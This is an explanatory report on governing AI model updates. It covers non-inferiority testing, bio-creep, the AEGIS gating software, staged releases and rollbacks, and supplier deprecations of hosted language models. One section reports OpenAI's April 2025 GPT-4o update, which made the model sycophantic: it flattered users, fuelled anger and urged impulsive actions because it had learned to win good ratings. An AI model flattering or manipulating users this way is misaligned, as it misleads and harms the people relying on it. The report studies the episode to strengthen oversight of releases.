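| Sensitivity | 41.0% (31.0 to 51.7) | 44.6% (34.4 to 55.3) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (81.5 to 90.5) | 88.0% (83.0 to 91.7) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the tool correctly clears. The margin was 10 points for both measures, so version 2 passed easily. The test did not show that version 2 is better, because both intervals for the difference include zero. The paper nevertheless argues that the improvement shows the added patient details provide information that the scan does not. That may be true, but these results are too uncertain to establish it.

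The flips can also be calculated from the published figures. The versions disagreed on 10 patients. Version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about the other two. Version 1 was right about 222 patients in all, so the negative flip rate was 2/222, or 0.9%. In those two cases, version 2 missed one patient with the disease and flagged one without it. Both were among the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the type of image Fibresolve is designed for. A rate this low is encouraging, though a radiologist should still look at those two scans.

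The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for the comparison between versions, which is easy to misread as proof that they are equally accurate. That figure matches a comparison of how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both. Comparing how many patients each version got right would give a p-value of about 0.11, since they disagreed on ten patients and one version was right on eight of them.

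#### What a 10-point margin allows

A 10-point loss of sensitivity matters more when a tool starts at 41% than when it starts higher. In a large enough study, a version with a true sensitivity of 32% could pass, although it would find about a fifth fewer of the patients with the disease. The plan also set minimum levels of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. The sensitivity minimum adds almost nothing, because the margin already sets a limit of 31%, but the specificity minimum is useful, because the margin alone would let specificity fall below 77%.

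The developers based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which was 31.0% for sensitivity. This has some logic, because the FDA authorised version 1 knowing that its true sensitivity might be that low, so a new version at the same level would be no worse than what the agency had risked accepting. But the interval is wide mainly because the study included only 83 patients with the disease. With 30, it would have been wider still, and the same reasoning would have justified a larger loss of sensitivity. It would make more sense to ask lung specialists how many extra missed diagnoses they would accept in return for the update's benefits.

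Version 2 would have passed even with a margin of 2 points, so the generous margin made no difference, but it could for version 3.

The people who reported these results had an interest in them, since they describe themselves as Fibresolve's developers and their affiliations include IMVARIA, the company that makes it. This is normal for medical devices, because regulators expect manufacturers to test their own products, and it does not make the figures wrong. A hospital deciding whether to accept version 2 could still reasonably ask for the patient-by-patient results, which the paper lists as available on request, and recount them.

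### Old test cases and new ones

The 300 patients were the same ones whose results had supported version 1's authorisation. Reusing them saved the cost of a new study and allowed a direct comparison on each patient. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the test was not an independent validation. Reusing a test set once is a small risk, but the risk grows with each reuse because developers learn something about the test cases from every result.

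Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated an extreme case in which a developer started with the best possible model, so any change could only make it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, tested each on the same 100 cases, and learned only whether it had passed. Each test had a 10% error rate, but the chance of approving at least one inferior version was 75%. By the end, the tests indicated that the area under the curve had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

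The simulated developer deliberately exploited the test, which most real developers would not do. But someone who keeps adjusting a model until it passes can get the same result by accident. The remedy is to have all the tests share one error budget, which gives each a stricter pass mark. The procedures that did this kept the chance of a bad approval to 10%.

Stricter pass marks also block good updates. In a second simulation, where most of the 15 possible updates were improvements, the simplest correction approved two on average, while the best procedure approved 5.5. The best procedure required the developer to specify in advance how they expected to update the model. The maker of a device with a change control plan has largely done this already.

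Collecting new test cases avoids the problem, but the new cases may be easier. Suppose the old version scored 0.6 on last year's patients and the new version scores 0.8 on this year's. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA recommend also running the old version on this year's patients. If it scores 0.8 too, the update did not improve the score, whereas a score of 0.6 would mean the whole gain came from the update.

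They give names to the two parts of the change. "Learning" is the new version's score minus the old version's score, both on the new data. "Potential" is how far the old version's score drops when it moves from the old data to the new. The two combine simply:

change in reported score = learning − potential

When the new cases are easier, potential is negative and the reported score rises even if the model has learned nothing. In one of their simulations, which used X-ray images from a changing mix of patients, the highest score came at the step where potential was lowest. An approver who saw only the scores would have thought this was the most successful update.

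Their third measure, "retention", is the new version's average score on earlier test sets, with recent sets counting for more. For a sepsis model retrained in spring 2020, a low score on patients from 2019 would have been a warning. Low retention matters less if the system no longer serves patients like those in the earlier sets.

### Bio-creep

Even when tests are run honestly and the margin is sensible, the small losses that the margin permits can add up to the gradual decline that FDA change control plans guard against. Researchers who study drug trials call this decline bio-creep.

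Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert catches 90% of cases. The hospital lets each update lose up to 2 points of sensitivity, and five updates in a row each lose the full 2 points. The hospital can compare each update with the version just before it (a moving reference) or with the original (a fixed reference).

| Update | Sensitivity | Loss from previous version | Moving reference | Loss from original | Fixed reference |
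|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2 points | Pass | 2 points | Pass |
| 2 | 86% | 2 points | Pass | 4 points | Fail |
| 3 | 84% | 2 points | Pass | 6 points | Fail |
| 4 | 82% | 2 points | Pass | 8 points | Fail |
| 5 | 80% | 2 points | Pass | 10 points | Fail |

With the moving reference, the number of missed cases doubles from 100 to 200 in every 1,000 without anyone breaking a rule. Using the fixed reference stops the decline at 88%.

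However, a fixed reference does not protect improvements. If the first update had raised sensitivity to 95%, a second update at 88% would still pass against the original, even though its sensitivity was 7 percentage points lower than that of the version in use. The hospital can prevent this by comparing each candidate with every version it has approved so far.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated these policies in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A new version could lose up to 5 points of sensitivity or specificity, but it had to be better on at least one. In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse switched with each proposal. Each change looked acceptable on its own, but together they made the model worse. In the second, the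 proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

| Policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, improvement then swings |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, under a shared error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

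The moving reference did worst in the first simulation and best in the second. The fixed reference did well in the first but did not prevent the loss of later gains in the second. Only the comparison with every approved version did well in both.

The strict policy is slower to approve good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole run under this policy, compared with 79.0% when the simulation approved everything. Both ended at about 80%, so the lower average came from patients spending longer on older versions.

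All of this assumes that the patients stay broadly the same. In a further simulation, conditions changed so often that the better version at one moment was the worse one soon after. The strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while leaving the first version alone would have given 77%. Feng (2020) studied this problem in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* and found that the best policy depended on how the data changed. Her method gives more weight to the policies that have worked best so far, and it lets the software withhold a prediction when no version looks reliable.

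She tested her method on ten years of intensive care records, using a model that predicted deaths in hospital and was retrained every quarter. Approving every retrained version without a test gave the lowest average error, slightly lower than her method's. She still considers blanket approval too risky, since nobody could have known in advance that the retrained versions would be good.

No automatic policy in these studies was safe in every setting, so people still have a role in overseeing updates. Feng and colleagues (2019) suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between. The reviewers could check whether the patients have changed enough to make the policy's comparisons misleading.

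### One page for the approver

A committee rarely has time to read a full validation report, but it can read a one-page summary. The hypothetical one below is for a retrained sepsis model, the kind of change that the four-tier policy sent to the full oversight committee.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change and reason | Retrained on patients from the past year, because the alert rate had been rising |
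| Test cases | 10,000 recent encounters at this hospital, 500 with sepsis. First use of these cases. Two earlier candidates failed on a previous set |
| Who ran the test | The hospital's analysts. The supplier did not see the test cases |
| Sensitivity | Original 62%, version in use 61%, new version 63% |
| Difference from the original | +1.0 point (95% interval −1.9 to +3.9). The margin, set before testing, was 2 points |
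| Sepsis cases that changed | Compared with the version in use, 22 newly caught and 12 newly missed. Negative flip rate 12/305, or 3.9% |
| False alarms | 2,010, compared with 2,040 for the version in use |
| Who lost out | Seven of the 12 newly missed patients were having chemotherapy. Among the 40 chemotherapy patients with sepsis, the number caught fell from 25 to 19 |
| Earlier test sets | Within 1 point of the version in use on cases from each of the past two years |
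| Not tested | Children, and a clinic that joined the hospital last month |

For a language model, the page should also include how often the old version gives different answers when run twice on the same cases.

The new version passes the formal test by only a tenth of a point, but it catches more sepsis with fewer false alarms. The chemotherapy result most needs discussion, because the new version catches fewer sepsis cases among these patients, who are especially vulnerable to infection. The numbers of cases are small, and the analysts noticed the pattern only after looking at the results, so it could be chance. Before deciding, the committee could ask a clinician to read the 12 records and have the analysts test more chemotherapy cases. If the pattern holds, the hospital could keep the current version for those patients and use the new one for everyone else.

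## Releasing, monitoring and reversing an update

Even careful testing can miss a fault, so the people who release an approved update should be prepared to withdraw it. They can introduce the new version in stages, agree beforehand on what would make them stop, and keep the old version ready to restore.

### A staged release

A release often begins with silent running, in which the new version processes live cases but nobody sees its output. Mass General Brigham did this with version 2 of the sepsis model. Silent running can expose faults that tests on stored cases miss, such as a laboratory feed that arrives an hour late. It cannot show how staff will respond to the new alerts.

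After that, a small share of users get the new version. A website can choose these users at random, but a hospital would do better to choose whole wards, because a nurse who received alerts from two versions would struggle to interpret either.

A small release limits harm but produces little evidence. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient encounters a week, 50 of them with sepsis, and starts with a tenth of its wards. Those wards will have about five sepsis cases a week. If the new version catches two of them when the hospital expected three, the model may be worse or the difference may be chance. A change in the number of alerts is easier to detect. At the rates in the hypothetical validation summary, the old version would flag about 23 patients a week on those wards, so a doubling would soon be obvious. Early stop conditions should therefore use signals that arrive quickly, and the hospital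 can use slower measures, such as missed cases, to decide whether to expand the release.

A plan for that retrained sepsis model might look like this:

| Stage | Who gets the new alerts | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 | Nobody (silent running) | More than 1% of patients have no score, or the new version would send 50% more alerts than the old one |
| Weeks 5–8 | A tenth of the wards | Alerts run 50% above the old version's for a week, or a patient comes to serious harm after the new version missed a case that the old one flagged |
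| Weeks 9–12 | All adult wards except cancer wards | The same conditions, or sensitivity more than 5 points below the old version's after 200 sepsis cases |
| Later | Cancer wards | The committee decides separately, because the new version caught fewer cases among chemotherapy patients |

The hospital should set these conditions before the release, just as it sets a test's pass mark before seeing the results. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for coordinating clinical work, keeps its escalation rules as numbered versions so that anyone can later check which rules applied. It also includes a kill switch outside the AI system and triggers for a downgrade. An external switch is sensible because a malfunctioning system may not shut itself down properly.

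On every shift, a named person needs the authority and computer access to restore the old version, and should have practised doing it. That person also needs a working copy of the old version, including its weights, threshold, input settings and the software that runs them. The surest way to know that the copy works is to keep running it silently, as the four health systems did with version 1 of the sepsis model.

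Monitoring has to continue after everyone has the new version. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of medical AI systems that can take actions, notes that performance can drift when data, workflows, tools or underlying models change. It therefore calls for continual monitoring and update procedures set in advance.

### When rollback fails

Even a working copy of the old version can fail if the data it receives have changed. Suppose a hospital switches its unit for lactate, a blood test used in sepsis care, from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre when it installs the new alert. A worrying result of 36 now appears in the record as 4. If the hospital goes back to the old version, the software will treat that 4 as a very low reading and may not flag the patient. The hospital can avoid this by changing data formats and models at different times, or by keeping a converter for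 the old version.

Users' habits can also make rollback risky. If nurses have relied on a better alert for six months, they may do fewer checks of their own. Returning to the weaker version would then leave patients less protected than they were before the update, so staff need a warning and may need to screen patients manually for a while.

Doctors may also have copied the new version's scores into referral letters, and developers may have used data from treatment based on those scores to train another model. Restoring the old software does not correct the letters or the other model. The hospital can find the affected records only if it labelled every score with the version that produced it.

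The old version is sometimes unavailable, for instance because a supplier has withdrawn it. It may also be unsafe, particularly if the hospital wanted an update because its patients had changed. A release plan should therefore include a way of working without either version.

### AEGIS

In *AEGIS* (2026), Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues describe software that judges the new version and the version in use separately. Each time developers retrain a model, AEGIS sorts the candidate into one of four categories. It also raises an alarm if the version in use appears to be at risk. The researchers, most of them at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, demonstrated it on a sepsis model with these main rules:

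| Result | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 | The candidate stays out of use |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version | People examine the candidate before any release |
| Conditional approval | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70, or a concern about trustworthiness, such as fairness | Release with closer monitoring |
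| Approve | None of the above | Release |
| Alarm, for the version in use | Sensitivity below 0.65 on the newest patients, a fall of about 0.02 to 0.03 from its earlier test result, or a drift score above 0.90 | People investigate the version in use |

AEGIS checks the four categories in this order and stops at the first match. The drift score is the share of 34 monitored inputs, such as summaries of vital signs, whose distribution in the newest batch of patients differs significantly from before.

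The researchers used public intensive care records and set aside 4,067 patients as a permanent test set. The first version had a sensitivity of 0.723 and a specificity of 0.933. They then retrained the model ten times, adding a new batch of patients each time. AEGIS approved the first five retrained versions, all of which had drift scores of zero. The researchers designed the later batches to be harder.

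| Iteration | New batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 patients from the original hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with drastically altered measurements | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 patients from the original hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve |
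| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted diagnoses and measurements | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

At iteration 6, the drift score of 0.412 led to conditional approval. Sensitivity had improved, but the share of patients without sepsis who would trigger a false alarm had risen from 7.1% to 11.9% since iteration 5. This broke no rule, because specificity had to stay above 0.60 and the comparison with the first version covered only sensitivity. By iteration 9 the false alarm rate was 14.4%, more than twice the first version's 6.7%, and AEGIS gave full approval. A hospital whose nurses already complain about too many alerts would need a stricter limit on false alarms.

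Iteration 7 passed the minimum of 0.66 easily, but its sensitivity was 0.021 below the first version's, more than the tolerance of 0.015. AEGIS therefore sent it to clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the drop to the second hospital's patients, who were still in the training data.

At iteration 10, sensitivity fell far below 0.65 and AEGIS rejected the candidate. The version in use also failed on the corrupted batch, so no safe version was available. But the area under the curve had fallen only from 0.919 to 0.912, so an approver who looked only at that figure would have seen almost nothing wrong.

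Rollback would not have solved the problem at iteration 10 either. The demonstration added every batch to the training data regardless of AEGIS's decision, so 25,000 corrupted records made up just over half of the data for any further retraining. The general design, however, calls for experts to review new data before developers train on it. A hospital following this design would need a way to remove a bad batch from the training data as well as restore an earlier model.

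#### Why iteration 8 passed

Iteration 8 had a sensitivity of 0.697, lower than that of iteration 7, which had gone to clinical review. This was 0.026 below the first version's sensitivity, a drop well beyond the tolerance. Under the published rules, iteration 8 should also have gone to clinical review, although the paper's results describe it as above all thresholds.

A test in which the researchers removed parts of the system partly explains this. The researchers report that without the alarm, iteration 8 would have gone to clinical review. The full system approved it because of a "gold-standard deferral" attached to the alarm. The Methods section also mentions this deferral but does not define it, and Afdideh and colleagues' March 2026 preprint does not mention it.

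The deferral probably switches off the comparison with the first version when the alarm sounds. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the test patients, iteration 8 was approved at least 93% of the time, which would be very unlikely if the comparison still applied. But this interpretation conflicts with the paper's statement that the alarm and the decision on the candidate are independent.

The two candidates differed by only 0.005, or about two patients if 8.8% of the test patients had sepsis, as in the first training set. More importantly, an undefined exception removed human review just when the incoming data looked least normal. Approval also didn't show that the new version would cope with those data, since the permanent test set contained none of them. A hospital using software like this should require a person to review any approval that comes with an alarm.

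#### What the drift score can detect

The researchers designed most of the shifts to produce particular results. For iteration 8, for example, they multiplied the measurements by five and then added a large offset. The patients from the second hospital in iteration 6 were real, but the researchers chose the mixture. The demonstration therefore tests whether AEGIS applies its rules as intended, but provides little evidence about whether it would catch an unplanned problem. The sepsis model was also unsuitable for clinical use because it used data from a patient's whole stay in intensive care, including how long the stay lasted.

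A separate test compared unaltered batches from the two hospitals. With 500 patients or more, the drift score always passed 0.30 for batches from the second hospital and never for those from the original one. With 200 patients it passed 0.30 only 11% of the time, and with 100 it never did. A unit that admits 20 patients a week would need about six months to collect 500.

The score also depends on batch size, because small differences become statistically significant with more patients. The same difference between hospitals gave an average score of 0.153 with 100 patients and 0.538 with 1,000. Anyone using such a score as a stop condition should therefore fix the batch size as well as the threshold.

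The drift score detects only changes in a model's inputs. If a hospital adopted a stricter definition of sepsis, the right answers would change while patients' vital signs stayed the same, and the score would remain at zero. The alarm's sensitivity checks might reveal the problem, but only after doctors had confirmed which patients had sepsis.

A second demonstration, on software that outlines brain tumours in scans, used real differences between groups of patients. AEGIS rejected the last five candidates because each scored below the last approved version, which had 0.742 on a scale where 1 is a perfect outline. It would still have rejected all five with a tolerance of 0.018, but with 0.019 it would have approved them all. Each approval would have lowered the standard for the next, which is another case of bio-creep, and the final version would have scored 0.698.

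### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model it has since retired, and withdrew the update within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

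Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests on stored prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the responses of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Expert testers who talked to the model were less positive. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

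The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, while the new training signal rewarded the model for earning good ratings. A model that had learned to please users would do well on such a test. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

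#### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the earlier version back first and paying users later on 29 April.

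Pairing a quick partial remedy with a slower full one worked well, but the rollout was too fast for the monitoring to protect many people. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so stopping at 1% of users over the weekend would have exposed roughly 5 million people or fewer. OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem in a smaller group, though, since it had not shown up in the A/B test. The rollback also could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

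Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely, without a sycophancy test. That criticism is fair, because the company already knew about the risk. But running the existing tests for longer would not necessarily have helped, because the useful warning came from people whose doubts did not have enough weight to stop the release.

#### The new approval rules

Before this episode, OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company tracked problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to measure progress. In May 2025 it promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgements or indirect measurements, even when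 A/B test results looked good.

OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its account, OpenAI does not say who makes the final decision or whether one tester's objection is enough to stop a launch.

OpenAI has since published broader tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 3 October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model with the 15 August version, using new tests that cover emotional reliance on the chatbot. Before it later released GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also piloted a check on conversations representative of recent use, with identifying details removed. This could reveal problems that specially written test prompts miss.

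These tests give approvers better evidence, but they do not determine whether a tester with doubts can stop a launch when the quantitative results look good. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether its May 2025 rule on blocking launches still applies.

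## When a supplier changes or withdraws the model

OpenAI could roll back its April 2025 update because it runs its own models. A hospital that rents a language model to draft discharge summaries cannot roll back an update itself. Its software sends each request to the supplier's API (application programming interface), and the supplier decides which model handles the request and how long that model stays available. The hospital is still responsible if a draft leaves out a drug allergy. Banks get little help with this problem from SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI.

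The hospital cannot refuse a supplier's change, but it can request a specific version, test that version on its own cases, and keep an alternative ready.

### Pinned versions and moving names

Every request names a model, and some names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refer to a pinned version, which is dated and does not change. The model behind other names can change. OpenAI's chat-latest points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. A hospital using that name would have had three changes of model in under four months without changing its own code. OpenAI offers chat-latest for trying out improvements and recommends other models for production use.

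Some model names don't make clear whether they refer to a fixed version. Many website plugins request "gpt-4o-mini" without a date, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model pages do not specify which dated version that means. A deployer should use the dated name if there is one, and otherwise ask the supplier whether the model behind the name can change.

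Even when a customer pins a model version, the supplier can still change the service around it. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for them. The names stayed the same, but the models became better at visual tasks, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Neither name includes a date, but a similar bug could affect a dated version too.

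Suppliers can also change settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed three settings that control randomness in a model's answers, including "temperature", from the October 2026 version of its API. Requests that include them fail under that version. In May 2026 OpenAI changed its default for customers' prompts from memory-only caching to 24-hour caching, except for organisations with a zero-data-retention arrangement. A hospital's record of where it holds patient data could therefore become wrong even though the model had not changed.

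### Three faults without a new version

In August and September 2025, many users complained that Claude models had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the service, none of which came from a new model version.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September |
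| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Word selection | 25–26 August | New code exposed a compiler bug that could make a model discard its most probable next word | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users much more than others.

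Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. When complaints surged on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them to the traffic change. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

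A hospital that used Sonnet 4 and tested it only when Anthropic announced a new version would have had no reason to run a test that August. Regular tests would have helped, but not immediately. If the hospital had sent 125 test requests a week, then at a rate of 0.8%, an average of one a week would have gone to the wrong server, and even that one might have produced an acceptable answer. At 16%, about 20 would have gone to the wrong server, which is much easier to notice.

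The faults also varied by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, and the corrupted output did not occur on third-party platforms. A customer with access to the same model on two platforms could have compared them and moved its traffic.

### A production contract and a release gate

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that deployers write down what they need from a rented model and check for themselves whether the model meets those needs. The paper calls this list of rules, each with a measurable threshold, a "production contract", although the supplier does not sign it.

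The deployer then groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and scores each group separately so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. In their example, an assistant that writes code for business software, the thresholds are:

- more than 95% of the database code passes its tests, and certain mandatory tests always pass;
- 100% of the outputs in JSON, a strict data format that other programs read, are correctly formatted;
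- 0% of the code violates the security checks.

For discharge summaries, an equivalent rule might be that every allergy in the patient's record appears in the draft.

The last part is a release gate. The deployer runs each prompt several times, records the model's name and the time, and compares the results with the thresholds. If any group falls short, people review the update before the deployer adopts it. They may rewrite the prompts, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and then test again.

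A gate of this kind can stop a move from one pinned version to another. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the changed service is already answering requests by the time the deployer tests it, so a failed test comes too late to stop the change but is a reason to activate the fallback.

#### What the small test found

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, covering login functions, data checking and structured output. They entered the prompts by hand through Claude's website and ran each one three to five times. Code for logins and databases stayed fairly stable between models, but structured output varied more. For example, Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that the researchers had not requested.

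They also found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They take this as a sign that Anthropic made an unannounced change, but it could equally be chance, since identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another. They could not tell whether anything had changed, because the website does not show exact version identifiers.

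The test shows that a small team can write such rules and find differences that matter to its own software. Chishti and colleagues also conclude that their method finds regressions that overall scores miss, but they publish no overall scores for comparison. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

Testing for a threshold of zero also takes many runs. Suppose a deployer runs eight prompts five times each, for 40 responses. If the model produced insecure code in one of every 50 responses on average, all 40 would be clean about 45% of the time. To catch a rare but serious failure, a deployer needs hundreds of responses or a separate check on every output.

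### How much notice suppliers give

A pinned version lasts only until the supplier retires it. The model still works between the deprecation notice and the shutdown date, after which requests to it fail. The table shows the minimum notice that OpenAI and Anthropic promise.

| Type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
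| OpenAI, specialised variants and image generation | 3 months | GPT-Image-2: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

OpenAI's policy allows a faster timeline if safety or compliance requires one, and OpenAI can also rewrite the policy. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* did not include image generation models in the three-month notice group, and GPT-Image-1.5 got six months' notice that June.

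Anthropic's minimum is shorter, but it also publishes a date for each active model before which it does not expect to retire that model, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. Customers can plan around these dates, though Anthropic labels them tentative. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of retired models, but this does not keep the models available to customers.

Companies that resell access may give much less notice. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its Copilot programming assistant 25 days' notice, although OpenAI kept offering the model for months afterwards. RWTH Aachen's *Default Model Update* (2026) gave users at the German university 12 days' notice that they would lose GPT-4o. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, as does Google for the version it manages itself, so a deployer needs to check the schedule of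 the company it buys from.

#### The GPT-4o notice

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down four API models on 14 January 2027: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller "mini" version of each. It gave three months' notice, half of what it promises in its policy for generally available models. None of the four is a preview, and none resembles OpenAI's examples of specialised variants (chat, coding and "deep research" versions).

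OpenAI gave no reason in the notice and did not invoke the exception for safety or compliance. A customer complained on the OpenAI Developer Forum that the shutdown came "without required notice", and the thread had no replies in mid-November. According to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), the January date still stood on 4 December. OpenAI most likely departed from its own policy, and it has not explained why. A deployer should therefore treat a published notice period as an intention unless the contract guarantees it.

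The recommended replacement for all four is GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released three weeks before the notice. Digital Matters points out that Luna costs less per token (the unit of text that suppliers charge for) but by default reasons before answering. This can slow answers, raise the total cost and break older software.

### Losing a fine-tuned model

When a supplier retires a base model, customers usually lose the versions they fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights, and those adjustments do not work on a different model. When OpenAI retired several older models on 23 October 2026, customers also lost the versions they had fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini.

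OpenAI has not always shut down fine-tuned models along with their base models. A customer's list of shutdown dates in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that fine-tuned versions of one GPT-3.5 model stayed available for two years after their base model was shut down. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) found that OpenAI's website still carried sentences from 2023 exempting fine-tuned models from two earlier retirements. A customer who read one of those sentences in 2026 could easily have thought their own model was exempt too.

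The usual remedy is to fine-tune a newer base model on the same examples, but OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to create new fine-tuned models from 6 January 2027. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 5 January could use the result for nine days before it was shut down. Digital Matters reports that no OpenAI base model will be available for retraining after the January shutdown.

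The customer keeps whatever it stored itself, so it should store copies of the training examples, test cases and the old model's answers. With these it can try giving a newer model detailed instructions and a few examples, or fine-tune a model whose weights it can download. Either way, the result is a new model and needs full validation. Several customers in the forum thread were angry about this, and one wrote of the "disproportionate amounts of time" people had spent tuning models to their needs.

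### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter.

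The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, on 26 June, while customers who used Fable 5 through the large cloud platforms had no fixed date for its return.

When Fable 5 came back, it would now fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging (RANE, 2026). A deployer that had tested Fable 5 on such tasks before 12 June therefore needed to test it again, although the name was the same.

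A notice period could not have helped customers here, and they had done nothing to cause the withdrawal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of people who use their AI tools. Such controls might let a customer keep access under a similar order, but only if the supplier could rely on them immediately.

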